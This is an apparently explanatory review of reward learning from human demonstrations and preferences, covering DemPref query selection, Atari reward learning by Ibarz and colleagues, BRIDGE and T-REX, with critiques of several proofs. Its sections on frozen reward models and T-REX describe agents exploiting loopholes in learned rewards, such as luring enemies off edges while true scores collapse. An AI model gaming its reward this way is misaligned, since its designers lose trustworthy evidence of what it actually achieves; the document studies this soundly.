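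Palan and colleagues scored questions by volume removal. When the robot multiplies its belief by the likelihood of an answer and does not rescale, the total probability drops from 1 to p, the probability that the robot had given to that answer. The answer has "removed" a volume of 1 − p. Averaged over the two possible answers, the expected removal is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is largest when p is one half, so the robot looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict.

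Bıyık and colleagues point out a flaw in this score. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, it cannot predict which copy the person will pick, so p is one half and the score is at its maximum. But the answer carries no information about w. Near-identical options have the same problem. In their example, a car learning how fast to merge, between 20 and 30 mph, asks whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1. The question splits the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

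Their replacement is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about w. It can be written as a difference of two entropies:

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid Q, w)\big]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which measures how hard the choice is for the person. A good question is therefore easy for the person to answer, but the robot cannot predict the answer. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible value.

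In the example, after the demonstration of B, the possible questions score as follows.

| Query | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A or A | 0.50 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| A or B | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| B or C | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Under volume removal, the useless question scores as high as the best one and higher than the other two. Robots that used volume removal still learned in practice, because the search for the highest-scoring pair of trajectories usually got stuck at a local optimum before it reached a useless pair. Bıyık writes that the method works "thanks to" these local optima.

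Offering an "About Equal" answer also helps, because identical trajectories then no longer get the top score. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with and without this option in four simulated tasks, using 100 random reward functions. Information gain learned faster in every case. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on its questions, especially early on.

They then tested the questions on people, without the "About Equal" option. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car (Driver) and a simulated robot that throws an object into baskets (Tosser), and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot with a seven-jointed arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In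 Driver and Tosser, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. In those two tasks, they later saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain.

Easy questions may lead people to underestimate what the robot has learned, according to later work by Habibian and colleagues that Bıyık and colleagues cite.

### When should it stop?

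Answering queries takes people's time, so Bıyık and colleagues give each query Q a cost c(Q), in the same units as the information gain. The robot asks the query whose information gain minus cost is highest, and stops when this difference is negative for every query.

Suppose that every question in the example costs 0.2 bits. The robot asks about A and C, because the answer is worth 0.27 bits. After the person chooses C, the most informative question is the same one again, now worth 0.19 bits, so the robot stops. (A repeated question has value here only because the model treats each answer as independent. A real person would probably just repeat the first answer.)

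Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this rule is optimal, but it has a gap. They argue that answers overlap, so on average an answer is worth no more after other answers than it is alone. They conclude that if the best single question isn't worth the effort of asking, a longer list of questions isn't either. This holds for a list fixed in advance, but DemPref picks each question after receiving the previous answer. An answer can make a well-chosen follow-up worth more than any question was at the start, so in principle the rule can stop too early.

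On four tasks with 100 simulated users, the robot stopped when its accumulated gain minus cost was close to the maximum. Bıyık and colleagues had set the size of the cost using other simulated users. In a real application, a designer would have to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time.

### Using the demonstration inside the questions

In the 2019 version, the demonstrations could also help generate the queries. On a complex robot, the search for a good query can produce two bad trajectories, which leaves the person little basis for choosing between them. Palan and colleagues addressed this with iterated correction, in which the person ranks the demonstration and two new trajectories. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next query, so every query includes at least one reasonable option.

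To compute the probability of a ranking, the method treats it as a series of choices, first the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \succ \xi_3 \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_2)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_3)}} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_2)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_3)}}$$

Ranking all the options gives more information than picking only the best one. In a separate simulation without demonstrations, ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five.

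To test iterated correction, Palan and colleagues generated 100 demonstrations for each of two simulated tasks and started the method from either the best or the worst of them. The table shows how many ordinary queries it took to match ten queries with iterated correction.

| Starting demonstration | Driver | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 | far more than 25 | about 20 |
| Best of 100 | about 20 | about 15 |

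The improvement was statistically significant in every case except Lunar Lander with the best demonstration. Palan and colleagues suggest that a good demonstration leaves less to correct, and that trajectories that improve on it tend to resemble it, whereas volume removal favours options that differ.

### Does it matter which comes first?

If the robot already has all its data, the order in which it processes the data doesn't affect its final belief. In the three-trajectory example, processing the answer before the demonstration gives the same belief, because the factors can be multiplied in any order. Order matters only when the robot is still choosing questions, because it uses its current belief to choose them.

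Theorem 2 of Bıyık and colleagues states that collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information about w as asking the questions first. The proof splits the total information from the demonstrations D and the answers q₁, q₂, … into two parts:

$$I(w; D, q_1, q_2, \dots) = I(w; D) + I(w; q_1, q_2, \dots \mid D)$$

The first part is the same in either order. The second part is what the answers add to the demonstrations. A robot that has already seen the demonstrations can use them to choose questions that make this second part large, but a robot that asks first can't. According to the proof, the robot that sees the demonstrations first therefore does at least as well.

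This is correct for a single question, because the robot picks the question with the highest gain given the demonstrations. It does not follow for several questions, because the best first question may not belong to the best set.

A constructed example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the demonstration leaves two independent yes-or-no facts about the reward unknown, each with even odds. Question X asks about the first and question Y about the second, and the person answers each correctly 99% of the time. The person always answers question Z correctly. Its correct answer is yes if both facts are true and no if both are false, and if only one is true, it depends on a third fact, also with even odds.

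On its own, question Z gives 1 bit of information, and X and Y give 0.92 each, so a greedy robot asks Z first. Asking X or Y next brings the total to 1.74 bits, whereas X and Y together would have given 1.84. If the answer to Z had been very likely to be no before the demonstration, a robot that asked its questions first would have skipped Z, asked X and Y, and had more information after seeing the demonstration.

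The loss in this example is small, but it can be much larger. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) studies a learner that must find out which group the true hypothesis belongs to, a problem that also covers noisy answers. The paper shows that with n hypotheses, greedily choosing the test with the most information gain can take on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best strategy, because some tests are far more useful together than separately. When answers are error-free and the learner must identify the hypothesis itself, the greedy method is guaranteed to be within a logarithmic factor of the best.

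*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) also notes that greedy information gain has no constant-factor guarantee when each question depends on earlier answers. Bıyık's thesis restates the order theorem and describes the queries as "(greedily)" optimal, but keeps the same inequality. The thesis also notes that information gain is not adaptive submodular, so a question can become more valuable as answers come in. The theorem would hold for a robot that could find the best whole sequence of questions, but finding that sequence is the NP-hard problem that DemPref avoids by choosing questions greedily.

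Bıyık and colleagues also tested the order of demonstrations and questions in simulation, on Driver, Tosser, Fetch and a simple linear system. They repeated the test for 100 random reward functions. Each run had 15 questions and only one demonstration, because more demonstrations would have made the gap between the two orders very small. Starting with the demonstration gave consistently better estimates than adding it after the questions, but the differences were small. Leaving the demonstration out made a much bigger difference, especially when the robot had asked only a few questions.

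So in these tests, having a demonstration mattered much more than its timing. But the demonstration was the best trajectory in a large precomputed set, which few people could match by hand. The theorem applies only if the robot will collect both kinds of feedback anyway. It does not show that a demonstration is worth the effort, or that a robot should start with one that may be misleading.

### How many questions does a demonstration save?

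Palan and colleagues measured this in three simulated tasks: Driver, Lunar Lander and a Fetch arm that must reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They chose the true weights by hand, generated demonstrations with a planning algorithm and simulated the person's answers. The robot chose its questions by volume removal. They scored the learned belief by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the sampled ones, which is 1 when the sampled weights all point in the same direction as the true ones.

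With one demonstration and ten queries, the robot reached an alignment that took many more queries without a demonstration.

| Task | Queries after one demonstration | Queries needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 questions. These figures are rough because each condition had only eight runs. Palan and colleagues also describe the runs as 25 questions long, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extrapolation.

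Starting with three demonstrations instead of one improved learning on Lunar Lander, and on Driver for about the first ten queries. On Fetch, three demonstrations were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on Fetch, so additional ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights. They recommend using one demonstration.

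The missing denominator may have contributed. If every possible trajectory has the same positive total for some feature, a demonstration contains no evidence about that feature's weight. The shortcut still pushes the weight up, and does so three times as strongly with three demonstrations as with one. Palan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The study on a physical arm

Fifteen people, six of them with experience in robotics, taught a physical Fetch robot the same reaching task in two ways. They gave five demonstrations to Bayesian IRL, and for DemPref they gave one demonstration and answered 15 queries. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts so that both methods learned about equally well from a simulated person. They used volume removal and left out iterated correction.

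The participants steered the arm with a keyboard, which many found hard. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy on each learned reward, and the participants watched the robot perform in a slightly different setting from the one used for teaching. Significantly more of them thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and significantly more would choose DemPref for a similar task (p = 0.02 for both).

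Bayesian IRL did worse than Palan and colleagues had expected. The robot often did not even reach for the goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test setting, the block was closer to the robot, and the penalty for passing it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. DemPref had this problem much less often. Palan and colleagues think better features and more varied training settings would also have helped IRL.

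Participants did not rate DemPref as easier to use (p = 0.30), even though it required only one demonstration. Each query took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 queries meant more than 11 minutes of waiting. One participant, quoted on the Stanford AI Lab blog, said the IRL system took less human time overall. Another found the queries hard to understand, a problem that information gain was later meant to address.

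The study shows that people preferred one demonstration plus 15 answers to five demonstrations. It doesn't show how much the one demonstration contributed, because no group answered queries without giving a demonstration. The evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of queries needed comes from the simulations, where a planner with access to the true reward produced the demonstration.

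## How do demonstrations help by guiding exploration?

In DemPref, a demonstration is evidence about the reward, and the robot can ask about any trajectory that its planner can compute. Most deep reinforcement learning agents have no such planner, so they can only show people clips of their current policy. A policy that starts out acting randomly may do nothing worth judging for a long time. A policy first trained to copy demonstrations can reach situations worth comparing from the start, even if the reward model learns nothing from the demonstrations.

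A demonstration can inform the reward, which changes which behaviour scores well. It can also guide exploration, which changes which behaviour the agent tries and which clips people judge. Guiding exploration helps even an agent that already has the correct reward. For example, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), an algorithm by Hester and colleagues, uses demonstrations this way to speed up training on a known reward.

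Suppose all the reward in a game comes from picking up a key, and an untrained policy does this in one clip in a thousand. Among 500 random pairs of clips, only about one pair will have a pickup in exactly one of its clips. In nearly all the others, the two clips are equally good, so comparing them gives the reward model no information about keys. If copying a demonstrator raises the share of clips with a pickup to one in twenty, nearly 50 of the 500 pairs become informative.

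### Learning Atari games without the score

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran the founding deep-learning experiment on combining the two signals. Their agents learned nine Atari video games without access to the score, which the researchers blacked out on the screen. Training had six steps:

1. An expert game tester records between three and nine episodes of play.
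2. The agent trains on these demonstrations alone.
3. The agent plays the game, a program draws pairs of random clips from its play, and an annotator judges 500 pairs.
4. The reward model trains on the annotator's answers.
5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent plays 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted rewards, the annotator judges some new pairs, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. This step repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million agent steps.

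The policy is a DQfD network. It estimates Q, the total future reward to expect from each action, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. One part of its training loss makes these estimates consistent with the predicted rewards. Another part applies only to the demonstrations, and penalises the network unless its estimate for the demonstrated action exceeds its estimate for every other action by at least 1. This margin is large compared with the predicted rewards, which are scaled to a standard deviation of 0.05, so it pushes the policy strongly towards the demonstrated actions. It applies throughout training because the demonstrations never leave the agent's memory.

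The reward model is a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. It takes four consecutive screen frames and outputs one number. The annotator compares two clips, each 25 agent steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and can prefer either one, call them equal or reject the pair as impossible to compare. Ibarz and colleagues fit the model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss and, like Christiano and colleagues, assumed that 10% of the answers were random. They drew the clips at random because choosing them by the reward model's uncertainty brought no improvement.

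So far the demonstrations shape only the policy. In some runs the researchers also passed them to the reward model as automatic labels. The program pairs each clip from the first 500 questions with a random clip from the demonstrations, and records the demonstration as the better one. This adds 1,000 answers without taking any human time, on the assumption that the expert plays better than a barely trained agent. Runs without automatic labels therefore isolate what demonstrations achieve through the policy.

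### Which games needed demonstrations?

In most runs, a program answered the questions according to the true score. The full schedule had 6,800 answers, and the shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and about 1,100. The table shows approximate average scores under the full schedule. Its last column is for DQfD agents trained on the true score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
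|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
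| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped a lot in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Ibarz and colleagues had picked the first three because they are hard to explore. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro and possibly in Seaquest, and made no significant difference in the other games.

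Demonstrations alone were not enough either. Agents trained with both demonstrations and preferences beat agents that only imitated in every game except Private Eye, and in six games they did so under every label schedule. (The paper's abstract counts seven wins, not eight.) In Pong and Enduro they clearly outplayed the demonstrator, which imitation alone cannot do. In six other games they scored well below the demonstrator, and in Montezuma's Revenge they scored less than a tenth as much. The demonstrations led these agents to parts of the game they would not have found otherwise, but did not give them the demonstrator's skill.

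### A starting point or a constant pull?

The imitation loss stays on throughout training, so the agents might have needed the demonstrations beyond the start. When Ibarz and colleagues phased the loss out during training, scores rose in Enduro, where the demonstrator was weak and copying held the agent back, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these last two games, which depended most on demonstrations, the agent had to keep imitating even after a good start.

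In Private Eye, adding preferences to imitation seriously damaged performance unless the researchers also added automatic labels. The game gives points so rarely that in most pairs neither clip contains any, and the annotator calls them equal. The reward model therefore learns little and probably outputs mostly noise, which draws the agent away from the demonstrated path. Automatic labels give the model some evidence that the demonstrated states are good. They also raised scores in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but hurt performance in Breakout, where the best strategy is to send the ball through a tunnel behind the wall. The demonstrator never did that, so the labels favoured clips of mediocre play.

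Demonstrations can guide exploration only so far, because an agent that has seen the right behaviour still abandons it if the learned reward favours something else. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. The demonstrator got high scores by surfacing repeatedly, but no agent learned to surface in any setup. The researchers had hidden the end of each game and replaced it with a small penalty, and an agent could more than make up for the penalty by staying down and shooting for longer. The reward model also couldn't learn from comparisons how many more points the game gives for bringing rescued divers to the surface than for shooting enemies, because error-free answers give only a ranking.

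The method was also sensitive to small visual differences. The researchers accidentally blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames, which reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied on demonstrations. Attempts to make the agent more robust hurt its performance.

### Human time and human answers

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The five demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to record, while giving 6,800 answers takes about nine hours at 750 an hour. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 answers, even the game with the worst relative result did better than the median game with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. The estimate counts an hour of an expert player's time the same as an hour of an annotator's,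 although annotators don't need to be skilled at the game.

The researchers repeated with human annotators the runs that combined demonstrations and preferences. The annotators were contractors without experience in reinforcement learning. Scores were similar to those with synthetic answers in most games, higher in Beamrider, and clearly lower in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Each human condition had a single run, so small differences mean little.

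Mistakes account for part of the shortfall. The contractors gave a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. In simulations, errors at this rate had little effect on most games but did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also judged clips by slightly different criteria from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

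The contractors used their answers to guide exploration, preferring clips in which the agent headed somewhere promising, even though their instructions were to judge only the visible outcome. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent repeated a fruitless movement because the reward model had learned to assign reward to the movement itself. Demonstrations did not have this problem, because they show the whole route to the goal.

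### Loopholes in a frozen reward model

A reward model is reliable only around the behaviour that people have judged. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. There, its predicted reward rose sharply while its true score collapsed, because it had found behaviour to which the model gave too much reward.

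In the original runs, where labelling continued, new labels corrected such errors, although the agent's score sometimes dropped first, especially when the labels were noisy. In all three games with severe loopholes, the agent depended on demonstrations to explore. This is probably because the clips in these games showed a narrow range of behaviour around the demonstrated routes, which left the reward model's predictions for other behaviour unchecked.

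### Can anything else guide exploration?

Demonstrations are one of several ways to get past useless early comparisons. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, describes PEBBLE, an algorithm that first trains the policy without any reward. The agent tries to maximise the entropy of the states it visits, that is, to spread its visits as evenly as possible over many states. Its first clips are then varied and show coherent movement, with no need for demonstrations.

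Varied behavior can still be irrelevant, because a robot arm can move in many ways that have nothing to do with its task. *SPEAR* (2026) addresses this with warm-up rewards from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. These rewards only need to encourage rough progress, such as approaching an object and touching it. The agent switches to the reward learned from preferences once its warm-up reward stops improving.

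A policy can also explore too little later in training. According to *PB²* (2025), a policy trained on the current reward model tends to keep producing similar clips, so later answers add little information. *PB²* proposes training a population of policies and rewarding them for behaving differently from one another. *SENIOR* (2025) instead gives a single agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states that resemble ones people have preferred.

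Ibarz and colleagues compared agents trained with demonstrations to one trained without them, which explored mainly through occasional random actions. Their results show that this agent needed guidance in the hard games, but not that demonstrations guide exploration better than these later methods.

### Does a copied policy try enough?

A policy that copies demonstrations too exactly may also explore too little. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, formalise this as coverage. A policy π covers the demonstrator's policy π_D if, for some constant c above zero, every state s and every action a satisfy

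$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge c\,\pi_D(a \mid s)$$

In words, the policy has some chance of taking each action the demonstrator might take. If c is small, it may need a very large number of attempts to take them all.

Behavioural cloning can fail this test. Suppose the demonstrator makes a crucial move 10% of the time in some state, and the recordings contain ten visits to that state. The chance that none of them includes the move is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A clone that reproduces the observed frequencies then never makes the move, so it cannot learn through practice where the move leads. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that with too few demonstrations, a clone can have at least a 50% chance of never making a move it needs to match the demonstrator.

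Random actions solve this at a price, because they also disrupt states in which the correct action is well known. The proposed alternative is to add variety only where the demonstrations leave doubt. If all policies are equally likely beforehand, the average of the demonstrator's possible policies, given the data, is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a) + 1}{N(s) + A}$$

where N(s, a) counts how often the demonstrator took the action in that state, N(s) counts the visits to the state, and A is the number of actions. With ten visits and four actions, an action that never appeared gets a probability of 1/14, about 7%. After a thousand visits it would get 0.1%. Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a small share of this policy into the ordinary clone, and prove that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as the clone, up to a constant factor, while covering the demonstrator.

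For robots, which rarely visit exactly the same state twice, they trained several networks on resampled demonstrations and added noise to the actions wherever the networks disagreed. They then let each policy practise for 1,000 attempts on three simulated manipulation tasks, labelled each attempt a success or failure, and used the labels to choose among the policy's proposed actions. Success rates rose from 59% with ordinary cloning to 74% with disagreement-based noise on the first task, from 70% to 75% on the second and from 45% to 52% on the third. On the second task, a fixed amount of noise did at least as well, at 78%. The policies learned from success labels rather than preferences, but the argument should carry over, since people cannot compare clips of an action that the agent never takes.

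### BRIDGE searches only near the demonstrator

In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) derive how many comparisons a demonstration saves for an algorithm called BRIDGE. BRIDGE uses demonstrations to rule out most policies before it requests any comparisons, and then requests comparisons only among the policies that remain.

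BRIDGE first fits a policy to the n demonstrations by behavioural cloning and estimates the environment's dynamics from the same data. It then forms a confidence set of every policy whose distribution over trajectories is close enough to that of the cloned policy. It measures closeness by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For two deterministic policies in the same environment, the squared distance is the probability that an episode reaches a state in which the policies would act differently. BRIDGE sets the radius so that the set contains the expert's policy with high probability, and the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

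The preference stage considers only policies in this set. In each round, BRIDGE estimates the reward weights from the answers so far and discards policies that are clearly worse than another in the set. From the rest, it picks the two policies whose comparison should be most informative. These are the two that differ most in features whose weights are still uncertain, with a bonus for visiting states where the dynamics are uncertain. A person then compares one trajectory from each policy.

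More demonstrations make this stage cheaper because policies that produce similar trajectories also have similar average features, and therefore similar rewards. In a small set, even the worst choice costs little. Macuglia and colleagues define the regret of a round as the gap between the expected reward of the best policy and the average expected reward of the two policies shown. Over T rounds, they bound the total by

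$$R_T \le \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

The symbol Õ hides constants and some logarithmic factors. γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits a state-action pair, so the second term is larger when the expert visits some pairs only rarely. For T = 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the terms are as follows.

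| Demonstrations n | First term | Second term if γ_min = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 1 |

The first term falls slowly until there are about as many demonstrations as rounds, then faster. If the number of rounds is fixed, both terms approach zero as n grows.

The bound is more useful for showing how its terms scale than for its numerical value. The full theorem in the appendix has further terms that shrink only as n^(−1/4), so halving one of them takes 16 times as many demonstrations. The formula for the radius also has large constants. In a world with 16 states, five actions and ten steps, like the gridworld in the paper's experiments, a 95% confidence set needs about 1.9 million demonstrations before its radius falls below 1, even with the most favourable value of γ_min. Hellinger distances never exceed 1, so a set with a larger radius excludes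 no policy.

The appendix also has a version for known dynamics that lacks the main bound's √T factor, which would mean almost constant regret. But the proof introduces that factor in one step and drops it in a later one without justification.

### Four control tasks

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on two small discrete worlds and two simulated robots, using synthetic preferences. In StarMDP, which has five states and four actions, the learner received two demonstrations. In the four-by-four gridworld, it received ten. For Reacher, a two-jointed arm that must touch a target, it received 20 demonstrations of 50 steps each. For Ant, a four-legged robot that must walk forward without flipping over, it received 30 demonstrations of 100 steps each. Macuglia and colleagues compared BRIDGE with behavioural cloning, which used no preferences, and an online preference learner by Saha and colleagues,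 which has no confidence set.

BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than both baselines in all four tasks, and narrowed its candidates faster than the preference learner. The regret figures are for the policy the algorithm currently rates best, while the theorem concerns the policies it shows to people.

In the gridworld, the researchers also measured how much of the policy space remains after the first stage. They randomly corrupted a share of the expert's actions and averaged the results over 100 runs.

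| Demonstrations | Policies left, clean data | 10% of actions random | 20% of actions random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With clean data, 80 demonstrations remove more than two thirds of the policies. With 10% noise, going from 80 demonstrations to 1,000 makes almost no difference, and with 20% noise the demonstrations rule out hardly any policies. The theorem's radius would have excluded none at any of these sample sizes, so the experiments must have used a much smaller one. The theorem's guarantee that the set contains the expert's policy therefore does not apply to these results.

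The choice of candidates also favours BRIDGE. In the gridworld, BRIDGE searched a confidence set of fewer than 50 policies, while the preference learner searched those policies plus enough random ones to make 1,000. For the robots, the researchers generated candidates by adding small or large amounts of noise to the cloned policy. Candidates close to the clone were therefore mostly good and distant ones mostly bad, so a filter that keeps the close ones was bound to help. The experiments confirm that a preference learner benefits from a good shortlist, but they are weaker evidence that demonstrations would produce one in an open-ended search.

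Results on Reacher also depended on the features used to compare trajectories. Learning was much easier with features built to match the true reward than with generic averages of states and actions, which could not represent the penalty for harsh movements. BRIDGE is given its features in advance, whereas the Atari agents had to learn a reward from raw images.

### When the demonstrator is not the best

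Macuglia and colleagues assume that the expert who gives the demonstrations is optimal for the reward that the preferences express, which limits what their theorem can show about combining the two signals. With unlimited demonstrations, copying such an expert already gives the best possible policy, which is why the regret bound goes to zero. Preferences only help choose among policies that a limited number of demonstrations cannot tell apart.

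The bound therefore cannot apply to an agent that uses preferences to outperform its demonstrator, as the Atari agents did in Pong. Their demonstrator lost by eight points on average and never won a game. A confidence set that shrank around this player's policy would eventually have excluded every winning policy, and more demonstrations would have made this happen sooner.

Suppose the demonstrator earns 0.1 less reward per episode than the best policy. As n grows, BRIDGE becomes confined to policies that perform like the demonstrator, so its regret over 1,000 rounds approaches 100, while the formula still gives a bound that approaches zero. The experiments did not test this case. Their experts were either exactly optimal or trained on the true reward, and the noise in the table consists of random slips, which left the confidence set large. A large set wastes questions but does not exclude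 good policies. A demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time would produce data as consistent as those in the clean column, so the set would shrink just as quickly around the wrong policy.

When Macuglia and colleagues made the radius too small in a test on Reacher, the confidence set lost its near-optimal policies and regret rose. When they made it large, BRIDGE performed almost like the preference learner without a confidence set. A designer who doubts the demonstrator can keep the radius large, but will then need to ask more questions.

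## Can a demonstration be treated as a set of preferences?

The Atari experiments already turned demonstrations into preferences by automatically labeling demonstrated clips as better than clips from a barely trained agent. If every demonstration counts as better than some other behavior, a single preference-style loss can fit the reward to both demonstrations and preferences, without a separate demonstration likelihood or a sum over all possible trajectories.

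A demonstration can be labeled as preferred to some alternative, but the alternative is hard to choose. The label is false if the alternative isn't worse than the demonstration, but an obviously worse alternative gives the reward model very little information.

### Comparing demonstrations with each other

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) compares demonstrations only with other demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. A person ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and a neural network learns a reward function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher total reward.

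T-REX can learn a useful reward even when all of the demonstrations are bad, as long as they are ranked. Ordinary IRL fits a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is nearly optimal, so it tends to reproduce the demonstrator's faults. T-REX instead fits a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. If three clumsy walkers cover one, two and three metres and are ranked in that order, a reward that grows with distance fits the ranking. An agent trained on that reward will try to walk farther than any of them did.

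Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network. T-REX therefore cuts a random segment from each demonstration in a pair and labels the one from the better demonstration as preferred. This produces thousands of training pairs, some with wrong labels because good demonstrations can contain stretches of bad play. In most Atari games, the preferred segment also had to start no earlier in its episode than the other segment, so that the end of a bad game was never labeled worse than the start of a good one.

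The demonstrations for three simulated robots, which had to move forward as fast as possible, came from a reinforcement learning agent at successive points in its training. The table shows the distance covered.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
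| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

On Hopper, nine poor demonstrations were enough for nearly the best possible result. On Ant, the learned reward matched the true one less well, and with 40 demonstrations the agent did far worse than the best demonstration.

In Atari, T-REX's best score from three training runs beat the best of its 12 demonstrations in seven of eight games. The exception was Hero, where T-REX scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 and the best demonstration scored 800, but the learned reward predicted true scores poorly, and the agent had found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge.

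Seven of these games also appear in the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, whose agents used 3,400 labels. T-REX scored higher in three of them (Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest) with at most 66 comparisons and much worse demonstrations. But each of those comparisons covers two complete plays of a game, so a person needs longer to make one than to compare two short clips.

The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When crowd workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, between 59% and 88% of the resulting pairs agreed with the true scores, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It scored almost zero in Enduro, which had the least accurate rankings. On the robots, assuming that later demonstrations were better worked about as well as using the true ranking in most tests. A recording of someone learning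 a task could therefore replace a ranking.

Giving each segment the label of its whole demonstration works best when the task repeats one motion, as running does. For long tasks with several stages, *SPLASH!* (2025) compares full trajectories instead. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, point out that every complete demonstration of a nut-assembly task ends with the same placement, regardless of the operator's skill, so the final segments carry no information about quality. They gave the network each moment's position in the demonstration and trained it to recognise stages that look alike in all demonstrations. Together with further training on the quality labels, this separated the scores of good, okay and bad demonstrations about four times as widely as plain preference learning did.

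### Comparing a demonstration with noisier copies

Often nobody has ranked the demonstrations, or they are all about equally good. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) addresses this by deliberately generating worse examples. Its method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), trains a policy by behavioural cloning and then runs it with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε and the cloned action otherwise. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

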